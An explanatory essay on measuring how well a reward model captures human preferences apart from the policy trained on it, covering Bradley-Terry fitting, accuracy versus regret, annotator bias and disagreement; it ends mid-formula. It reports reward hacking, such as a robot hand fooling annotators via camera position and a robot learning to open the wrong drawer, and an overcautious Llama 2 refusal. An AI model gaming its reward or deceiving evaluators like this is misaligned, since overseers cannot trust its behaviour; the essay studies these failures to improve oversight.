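# Measuring how accurately a reward model captures human preferences, apart from the policy trained on it

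## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to be accurate?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output, giving higher numbers to outputs that people would like better. For a language model, it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score for the whole answer. Developers use reward models in place of human judges, mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a hand-written scoring rule.

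The method exists because such rules are very hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city, and a reward function for text is no easier to specify. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No test settles this, yet most readers can pick one. A reward model is trained on many such picks to score any output, including outputs that no person has read. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using the scores to select data for fine-tuning, to rank candidate answers when a system is in use, and to train the policy, the system whose behaviour the scores shape.

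### The chain from preference to policy

Several steps lie between what people want and what the policy ends up doing, and each can go wrong separately. The chain starts with the ground-truth reward, r*, a function that gives every answer the value it truly has for people. Nobody can observe r*. What developers can observe is choices: an annotator looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The human preference function, h, is the process that turns true preferences into those choices, with whatever inattention, ignorance or bias the annotators bring to the job. A reward learning algorithm, A, then fits a function to the recorded choices, and that function is the reward model, r̂ (read "r-hat"). Policy training comes after all of this, at the double bar:

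r* → h → recorded choices → A → r̂ ‖ policy training → policy

Everything to the left of the bar composes into one mapping:

r̂ = A(h(r*))

The policy does not appear in the formula. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also separates the reward model from the policy, using one algorithm that produces a reward model from preference data and another that produces a trained policy from a starting policy and a reward model. The formula is simplified, since the annotators' choices also depend on which pairs they happen to get.

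In some set-ups, earlier policies influence which pairs the labeller compares. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop of four phases. The current policy, random at first, produces behaviour; a labeller compares pairs of clips; the algorithm infers a reward; and the policy trains on that reward. Within each round, though, the recorded choices determine r̂ before policy training begins.

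It is easy to confuse h and A because most learning algorithms include a guess about how people choose. A simulation can separate them. In the synthetic experiments of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a programmed annotator used the ground-truth reward to generate choices, and the learning algorithm received the choices but not the reward.

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. Suppose that r* gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 1.5. (The true gap is surely wider, but a narrow one is more instructive.) An annotator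 reads both and picks the Rayleigh answer, or occasionally the vague one; h represents this step. The record then holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the r* scores, and usually not how sure the annotator was. Some interfaces ask how much better one answer is, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The algorithm adjusts r̂ until chosen answers tend to outscore rejected ones across all the records. The finished r̂ might give the two answers 0.9 and 0.3. If a developer then trains a policy against r̂, the policy will produce more answers like the Rayleigh one.

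### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices back to scores, the algorithm needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and says that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

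P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the Rayleigh answer has a reward of 2.0 and the vague one 1.5, the difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, so about 62 out of 100 annotators would pick the Rayleigh answer and 38 the vague one. Under this model, all 100 annotators share the same r*, and the 38 choices differ because of noise, not because those annotators have a different view of what makes a good answer.

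Fitting runs the formula in the other direction. For each record, with x as the prompt, the training loss is:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected))

The algorithm minimises the average of this loss over the dataset to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If r̂ currently gives the two answers 2.0 and 1.5 and the annotator chose the Rayleigh answer, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the loss would be 0.97, and training would push the scores together and eventually reverse their order. With all 100 choices in the data, split 62 to 38, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(62/38), or about 0.49, so the algorithm nearly recovers the true gap of 0.5 from the choices alone.

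The data determine only the gap between two scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Scores of 102.0 and 101.5 fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.5, so a score of 2.0 on its own carries no information.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, and does not directly measure how strongly they prefer it. A gap of 5 corresponds to annotators picking the same answer more than 99 times in 100. If they picked it every time, a wider gap would always lower the loss, even if each annotator only slightly preferred that answer.

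In practice, r̂ is a language model with a small extra layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token of the answer to a single number. Developers commonly train it for only one pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting.

The Bradley-Terry formula has two roles. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it can be read as a description of how the labels were produced, which makes it a hypothesis about h, and the loss builds the same formula into A. When the hypothesis is right, the two match, as in the arithmetic above. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and real annotators can depart from it in ways that no amount of data can fix.

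### Getting a policy out of the scores

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n. The system samples n answers to a prompt, r̂ scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change.

Policy gradient methods change the language model's parameters. In the best known, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model repeatedly generates answers, r̂ scores them, and a parameter update makes high-scoring answers more probable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to be maximised as the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

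Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Zhong and colleagues call its reward implicit, since one can compute a score for any answer from the probabilities that the models assign to it. They add that such scores generally do worse than explicit reward models. DPO removes the double bar from the chain because it learns the reward and trains the policy in a single step, so there is no finished r̂ to examine beforehand.

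### Pairwise accuracy and regret

The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. In the definition that Razin and colleagues use, for a prompt x and answer pairs (y, y′) drawn from some distribution D:

accuracy(r̂) = P[ sign(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)) ]

The sign is +1, 0 or −1, so only the order of the two scores matters. Guessing at random gets about half the pairs right. A reward model has a separate accuracy for each choice of prompts and each D, and its accuracy on easy pairs, such as the two sky answers, is weak evidence of its accuracy on pairs of good answers that differ in a small detail.

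Regret measures the policy. Let J(π) be the average ground-truth reward of the answers that a policy π produces. Wen and colleagues define the regret of a policy trained on r̂ as:

regret(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values of J that any policy can reach within a set KL divergence from the starting policy. Regret ranges from 0, when following r̂ instead of r* loses nothing, to 1, when the policy is as bad as the KL limit permits. Nobody can search all the policies of a language model for the best and worst, so Wen and colleagues compute a substitute. They train one policy on r̂ and another, with identical settings, on a function that stands in for r*, then divide the first policy's gain by the second's. If both start at 1.0 and reach 2.5 and 3.0, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. Unlike with regret, a higher ratio is better.

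Two reward models can have the same accuracy but lead to different regret. Suppose four answers have ground-truth rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Model P swaps the bottom two answers and model Q swaps the top two, so each orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. If a system samples exactly these four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it returns the best answer under model P but the second-best under model Q, losing one point of reward. Pairwise accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, while regret depends on which answer the policy returns. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that work in this field tacitly assumes the learned reward has the same optimal policy as the true one, a condition that only model P would meet here.

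### Accurate about what?

Both formulas contain r*, which nobody knows. Evaluators working with real data therefore replace the sign of the r* difference in the definition of accuracy with the annotator's recorded choice, so the number measures agreement with recorded choices instead of with r*. In the sky example, where the gap is 0.5, even a perfect reward model would agree with a single annotator's recorded choice only 62% of the time, and so would look mediocre.

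So it matters what an evaluator means by "accurate". The most modest meaning is agreement with the annotators' labels. This is the only meaning under which accuracy can be counted directly, but it credits r̂ for reproducing the annotators' mistakes along with their preferences. For example, a third answer to the sky question might say, fluently and confidently, that the sky reflects the blue of the ocean. Annotators who know no physics may well choose it over the Rayleigh answer, and a reward model that ranks it first would then be accurate about the labels.

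A more demanding target is what the same annotators would say if they had time to reflect, the relevant facts and a clear head. Most of them would presumably drop the ocean answer if they were shown a physics textbook. Economists have long discussed the gap between what people choose and what they prefer. Lambert traces the idea to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different, and to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can pick the more flattering of two answers every time and wish that they did not.

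"Accurate" may also mean tracking what is actually better for people, whatever they think. Suppose someone asks for comments on a business plan. They may prefer warm praise to a critical answer, still prefer it after thinking it over, and then lose their savings. A reward model that matched their considered view would rank the praise first. To show that this ranking is wrong, an evaluator needs a standard other than the annotators' opinions, such as how the business fared.

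From here on, ground truth means the preferences people would have on reflection, so r* ranks answers as people would if their judgement were free of the slips and biases that h introduces. The labels themselves cannot be the ground truth, because h would then have nothing to distort and no reward model could be better than its data. Defining ground truth as what actually benefits people would require a theory of welfare, which preference data do not supply. Reflective preferences cannot be observed directly either, so every experiment must use a more accessible substitute, and its results hold for r* only to the extent that the substitute is accurate.

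Razin and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF assumes the existence of r*, an unknown ground-truth reward that encodes at least some aspects of human preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) divides this assumption into two premises, that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured, and reports disagreement about both. Some behavioural economists hold that "preference" is less a fact about what people value than a convenient label for a mixture of psychological dispositions, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints. The paper also notes that preferences change with experience, which a fixed function cannot capture, and describes reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of human values. The assumption is much more plausible for the sky question,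 where one answer is plainly worse, than for the goldfish poems, where there may be nothing to find beyond a split among annotators.

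## Why measure the reward model separately from the policy?

Researchers have usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy in its environment. They trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from comparisons. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, break the method into three steps: learn a reward, train a policy on it, and score that policy with a known ground-truth reward. The last step works only in games and simulations where a programmer wrote the ground-truth reward. For a language model, researchers instead use human judges or benchmarks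 to evaluate the policy's answers.

People will use the policy, so testing it comes closest to measuring what matters. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a full RLHF run, followed by tests of the resulting language model, as the gold standard for judging a reward model, but also as prohibitively expensive.

### Problems with the rollout method

Comparing reward models through the policies trained on them takes at least one training run per model, and usually several, because reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed. Gleave and colleagues compared six reward functions on a toy task in which a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. They used nine seeds for each reward function in each of two mazes, for a total of 108 training runs. A developer choosing among ten reward models for a large language model could rarely afford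 a similar experiment.

Even with unlimited computing power, the trained policy's performance would be hard to interpret. A policy may do badly because r̂ is wrong or because the optimiser, the algorithm that trains the policy, trained it poorly on a good r̂. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, list brittle algorithms, poorly chosen settings and chance among the ordinary causes of such failures. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that nobody knows how much the evaluation of a reward model depends on ad hoc choices such as the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. Two laboratories could test the same reward model and reach different conclusions only because one trained its policy for longer.

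Testing a reward model through a policy also reveals faults late, because the tester needs a trained policy first. For a chatbot in a laboratory, this mostly wastes money. Wulfe and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car or a system that recommends medical treatment, running an experimental policy to see what happens may not be an option.

Finally, testing a policy reveals only the behaviour it settles on. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. These objections have led to several measures that compare rewards without training a policy, including EPIC, DARD and PPAC.

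### Which faults a policy test hides

The table crosses the quality of the reward model with the strength of the optimiser.

| | Strong optimiser | Weak optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reward model** | The policy is good. The tester rightly accepts the reward model. | The policy is poor. The tester wrongly blames the reward model. |
| **Faulty reward model** | The policy exploits the fault. The tester rightly rejects the reward model, if the test reveals the exploit. | The policy never reaches the fault and behaves well. The tester wrongly accepts the reward model. |

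Testing only the policy doesn't show how much the reward model and the optimiser each contributed to a good or poor result. A poor policy, for example, could come from a faulty reward model with a strong optimiser or from a sound reward model with a weak one.

A faulty reward model with a weak optimiser is the most worrying combination because nothing prompts anyone to look further. In best-of-n sampling, n controls how hard the system optimises. Suppose that r̂ scores the false answer about the sky reflecting the ocean above every other answer, and that the language model writes this answer once in 100 samples. With n = 4, the ocean answer is among the four samples about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04), and the system returns it whenever it appears. A tester who reads ten of the system's answers has a two-in-three chance of not seeing it (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). With n = 256, the system returns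 the ocean answer 92% of the time. The reward model is identical in both cases, so a developer who approved it at n = 4 would see the error far more often after raising n.

Gleave and colleagues found in their maze task that a policy can perform well even when the reward learned with it is poor. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, called the generator, at the same time as the reward. Two versions of the method produced generators with average ground-truth returns of −5.43 and −5.05, where numbers nearer zero are better. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward got −5.19, so anyone judging the learned rewards by their generators would have accepted both. But new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The generators apparently kept to the part of the maze where the learned reward was reasonable, so their success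 was little evidence of the reward's quality elsewhere.

A tester may also miss a fault when the optimiser is strong. Wang and colleagues warn that a flawed reward model can look strong when the policy exploits it for high returns. This mainly misleads testers who rely on the score on r̂ itself or on another measure with the same flaw. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case, in which even a correct measure of task success did not reveal the problem. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores the robot's behaviour from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, which would suggest a good reward model. But the share of runs in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers replaced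 Robometer with the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, well within the margin of error.

The fault also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials of each kind of policy, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3% before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on task completion. Testers could see these differences only by counting wrong-drawer failures separately.

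### Judging the policy by the approval that trained it

Outside simulations there is no programmed ground truth, so people judge the policy. Casper and colleagues object that human approval is then both the training signal and the evaluation signal, which makes training and evaluation failures correlated. The judges are likely to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

In one experiment, annotators watched two-dimensional images of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of moving towards the object, because the two looked the same from that camera. If the same annotators had judged the finished policy through the same camera, they would presumably have approved of it again. Similarly, judges who know no physics would be satisfied with a policy that writes the ocean answer.

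Measuring the reward model separately does not expose the annotators' mistakes if the reference is the same annotators' labels. The reference needs to come from a source that does not share their weaknesses, such as a second camera or a physicist. Using such a reference takes less work in a separate evaluation, because the physicist can judge a fixed set of answer pairs once and developers can then score every candidate reward model on that set. A policy test needs fresh judgements for each new policy's answers.

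### Inspecting the reward function itself

One can also try to work out what rule a reward model has learned, rather than comparing its scores with a reference. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, suggest that this may be easier than working out what a policy is doing. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport. A goal can be much simpler than the means of reaching it, and Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as policies become more capable.

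Their clearest example is an agent that moves around a small grid towards a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal block and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a neural network to the true reward values, so the training data contained no annotator errors. They then computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's output. The map suggested that the network had instead learned to output 0 whenever a goal block is visible and 1 whenever none is. The two rules agree in the original grid because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it.

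Michaud and colleagues checked this with images they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal block, the output was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them.

Testing the policy would not have revealed the problem, because policies trained on the wrong rule got almost the same ground-truth return as policies trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goal blocks. But that rule would fail badly in a grid with an object that removes all the goal blocks, since the agent would get its reward by heading for that object.

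Inspecting a reward model can reveal faults that do little harm. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended heavily on the score display at the edge of the screen, and its output became noisy when the researchers erased the display. A policy trained on the noisy reward still played fairly well. Saliency maps show what the reward depends on, but not whether that dependence would change a policy's behavior.

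### When the two stages separate

The double bar between the reward model and policy training marks a real boundary only if three conditions hold. The policy stage must learn about people's preferences only through r̂, the labels must exist before policy training begins, and the evaluator must specify which prompts and answers the measurement covers.

If the starting model, the prompts and the optimiser's settings are fixed, the requirement that preferences arrive only through r̂ amounts to:

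P(policy | r̂, labels, r*) = P(policy | r̂)

Once you know r̂, also knowing the labels or the true preferences doesn't help you predict the policy. Two groups of annotators whose labels produced the same r̂ would get the same policy, apart from randomness in training. Any misrepresentation of their preferences is therefore already present in r̂, and an evaluator can look for it before policy training starts.

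DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Lambert and Calandra (2023) write in *The Alignment Ceiling* that tying the reward and the policy together removes one way the two could be mismatched, but makes each harder to study alone. Developers still have to choose good preference data and evaluate the result.

Many developers also collect labels in rounds, on outputs from the policy as it trains. Casper and colleagues describe how errors can build up this way. For example, if r̂ underrates short answers, the policy stops writing them, the next batch of pairs contains none, and the annotators can't show that they like them. Collecting every label in advance avoids this loop, but r̂ tends to be inaccurate on outputs unlike its training data, and policy training moves towards such outputs.

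*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* measured what such a loop does to the reward in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, using a programmed labeller. The researchers varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the policy inside the loop but made the learned reward worse, as new policies trained from scratch on it earned less ground-truth return. The suspected cause is that a skilled policy gives the labeller almost entirely clips of good running, so the reward model gets little data on how to get from bad running to good. The effect may not be general, since the researchers saw no significant increase in failures when they lengthened training in much simpler environments.

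An evaluator can still freeze r̂ at the end of any round and measure it. The measurement applies only to that round's r̂, and the policy trained alongside it is poor evidence of its quality. The same paper argues that a developer who keeps this policy and discards the reward has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, with the reward serving as a training aid.

The choice of evaluation set is the condition evaluators most easily neglect. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, gives information only about the situations that occur during the test. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy was worse at predicting which reward model would produce the better policy when it was measured on prompts different from the training prompts.

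The drawer experiment shows that an average can hide poor accuracy on the comparison that matters. On runs from the robot's initial policy, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17% of the failures at that stage, and most of the others were easy to score correctly because the robot made little progress. A separate evaluation that reported only the 85% would not have revealed the fault, and neither did the success rate.

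### Does a reward model have any quality apart from its use?

An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Developers train such a model to predict accurately because they want good decisions, but a more accurate model can lead to worse ones. In RLHF, they train the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to score highly on the reward model, and then judge the policy by evaluations used in neither step. Progress on one of these objectives does not necessarily bring progress on the others. As one symptom, the paper mentions a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program.

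On this view, a good reward model is one whose scores correlate well with later evaluations of the policy. Lambert makes the point more bluntly in his course, calling benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The argument, taken further than either author takes it, implies that a reward model has no quality apart from its use. Misjudging answers that no policy will ever write does no harm, but errors about the best answers can be ruinous. Proofs that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy give the argument some mathematical support.

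The argument is right that accuracy alone does not show whether a reward model will be useful, but that does not justify the rollout method. Developers may use the same r̂ to filter training data, to pick the best of 16 answers, and to train a small policy this year and a larger one next year. If quality exists only in use, r̂ has a different quality in each of these uses, and a policy test measures only one of them. Agreement with r* on a specified set of pairs is the same in every use, even if it matters more in some than in others. The proposed standard also requires trustworthy later evaluations, and for a chatbot those often depend on human approval again.

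Lambert and Calandra recommend studying each part of the system separately, for instance by holding the evaluation fixed while varying the reward model, so that the effects of one part aren't confused with those of another. They also call for testing reward models for consistency, calibration and resistance to adversarial attack, none of which requires training a new policy.

An evaluation can take the policy into account without training one. Luo and colleagues collect runs from the initial policy, sort them by outcome, and compare each outcome's average score with the average for the runs it could replace. Training should make an outcome more common if it scores higher than its competitors, whether or not the user wanted it. They tried this on a task in which a robot has to stack a particular cube and may stack a decoy instead. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements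 of the cubes would go wrong. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. They report that the check's prediction held in all nine studies in which they ran it. The check relies on someone thinking of the decoy beforehand, because the average doesn't reveal a failure that nobody has counted as a separate outcome.

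## What must be assumed about human judgement for true preferences to be recoverable?

If a developer could collect unlimited choices on every possible pair of answers, chance would no longer matter, and any remaining difference between r̂ and r* would come from h or from what the learning algorithm assumes about h. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Whether r* is identifiable depends on the kinds of mistakes annotators make.

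Even flawless annotators' judgements do not fully determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the reward. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if, for example, r̂ adds 5 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracts 3 from every answer to another. Best-of-n also chooses among answers to a single prompt, so it returns the same answer as before. But a developer who keeps every training example that scores above 2 may now keep bad answers to the first prompt and discard good answers to the second.

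Perfectly consistent annotators reveal less about the strength of their preferences than noisy ones. If everyone always picks the better answer, the choices show only the order. Three answers worth 0, 1 and 10 would produce the same choices as three answers worth 0, 9 and 10. The gaps matter because reinforcement learning maximises the average score. Always giving the middle answer averages 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, while giving the best and worst answers equally often averages 5 in both. Noisy choices reveal the gaps only if the noise has the form that the algorithm assumes.

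### Random mistakes

Suppose that annotators press the wrong button on a fraction ε of all pairs, whatever the answers say. If they would otherwise pick the better answer with probability P, they now record it as the winner with probability:

ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With ε = 0.2, the Rayleigh answer wins 57% of comparisons instead of 62%. In any pair, the answer that wins most comparisons at ε = 0 still does so as long as ε is below one half. At exactly one half, the choices carry no information, and above it the algorithm learns the reverse order.

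The mistakes also distort the scale by shrinking large gaps between answers proportionally more than small ones. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.30, while a gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36. No gap can appear larger than log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, because even the worst answer wins at least a fifth of the time. An algorithm given ε could correct this distortion by inverting the formula.

Random mistakes of this kind can be detected from annotators' choices. For example, if three answers have true rewards of 0, 2.5 and 5, the choices between neighbouring answers imply a gap of 1.12 for each pair under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the gap between the best and the worst should be 2.25. But when annotators compare those two directly, their choices imply a gap of only 1.36. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so a careful developer could notice that the formula is wrong here.

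Annotators' mistakes must be random with respect to the answers they judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, consider annotators who misjudge the quality of each answer by a random amount. They prove that, under mild conditions, unlimited data recover the correct order of the answers if these errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The proof does not cover annotators who judge short answers reliably but guess at the quality of long technical ones.

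### A consistent bias

Suppose now that the vague sky answer is longer and that annotators unconsciously add 1 point for length. They then compare 2.0 for the Rayleigh answer with 2.5 for the vague one, and the probability that they pick the Rayleigh answer falls from 0.62 to 0.38. The algorithm learns a gap of 0.5 in favour of the vague answer, and more data will only make this wrong estimate more precise.

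If b is the bonus that annotators give each answer, the choice probability becomes:

P(first preferred) = σ((r*₁ + b₁) − (r*₂ + b₂))

A reward model that adds the length bonus b to the true reward r* fits these choices perfectly, so the developer sees none of the inconsistencies that random mistakes produce. The choices look the same as those of people who truly value length, as people do on some prompts. To separate r* from b, the developer needs other information, such as the size of the bonus or a reliable judgement that some answers are longer only because of padding.

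If the bonus always lies between 0 and δ, the answer with the highest r̂ is at most δ worse than the best available one, so a small bias does limited harm when a system selects among answers. A bonus that grows with every extra paragraph has no such limit, and a policy in training can keep adding paragraphs.

### Annotators who want different things

The algorithm can also go wrong when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone picks the answer they value more, so A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model treats the split as noise and scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet A's average value is 0.6 and B's is 4. The data would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much more the person values the answer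 they chose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

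They also prove what standard preference learning computes in such cases. If annotators compare uniformly random pairs and r̂ is flexible enough, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other answers:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but adding a third can change the result. If the 60% group ranks A above B above C, and the 40% group ranks B above C above A, then A beats each rival 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for a Borda count of 0.7. The reward model now ranks B first, even though everyone's preference between A and B is unchanged.

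As the paper notes, this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Borda count also undervalues answers that divide people. In a synthetic experiment, the alternatives were numbers a between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 were always worth a. Those at 0.8 or above were worth 2a half the time and 0 otherwise, so their average value was still a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks a = 1, the alternative with the highest average value, level with a = 0.45.

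Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will in some cases fail to recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data. But average value may not be the right target. It gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly, and the researchers warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the two groups would still disagree after reflection, there is no single r* until someone makes an ethical decision about how to combine their preferences.

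A reward model can at least show where annotators disagree. "Distributional Preference Learning" describes a method of the same name that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. It was tested on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the model was not told which criterion applied to each choice. The content of the answers explained 53% of the variation in the estimated scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone.

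On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. For one version of the new method, the error rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 32% to 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This works because it penalises answers that some annotators would strongly reject.

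### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

In robotics and games, annotators usually compare short clips of behaviour, and it is less clear what they are judging. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that people look instead at how good the decisions in the clip were. The paper measures this by the clip's regret, a narrower notion than the regret of a policy. When actions have predictable results, it is:

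regret(clip) = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position. A clip's regret is V at its start minus the sum of the clip's reward and V at its end. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so an annotator who judges by summed reward would be indifferent. The clip towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. An annotator who judges by regret picks the clip towards the goal with probability σ(4), or 98%. An algorithm that assumes annotators judge by summed reward would infer from the same choices that the clip towards the goal earned 4 points more than the other, although both earned −2.

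The two models can rank the same pair of clips differently. In the paper's example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but the second has the lower regret, and the researchers suspect most readers would prefer the second.

Unlimited choices based on regret provably identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as r*. Choices based on summed reward may not do so when annotators make no random errors, when runs from the same position can have different lengths, or when each clip contains only one step. Run length matters because comparisons between clips with the same number of steps don't change if a constant is added to the reward for every step. For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points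 to every step leaves those comparisons the same, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and would do best by never reaching the goal.

In a grid-world game, the regret model also predicted real people's choices better, and its rewards led to policies that better matched human preferences. However, it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they would not prefer a clip of somebody buying a winning lottery ticket just because the ticket won. For a chatbot, both models give the same choice probabilities if annotators compare complete answers to the same prompt and each answer ends the episode.

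### False beliefs about what the AI did

Annotators may choose sensibly but be mistaken about what they are looking at. The annotators who approved when the robot hand was between the camera and the object wanted it to grasp the object and believed it had. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the annotator believed had happened instead of the actual behaviour.

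They describe each run of behaviour by a list of features that matter to the annotator. The run's true value is the sum of the features it actually has, each multiplied by how much the annotator likes it. The annotator's feedback follows the same formula, but with the features that the annotator believes the run has:

true value = Σ (actual amount of feature × liking)

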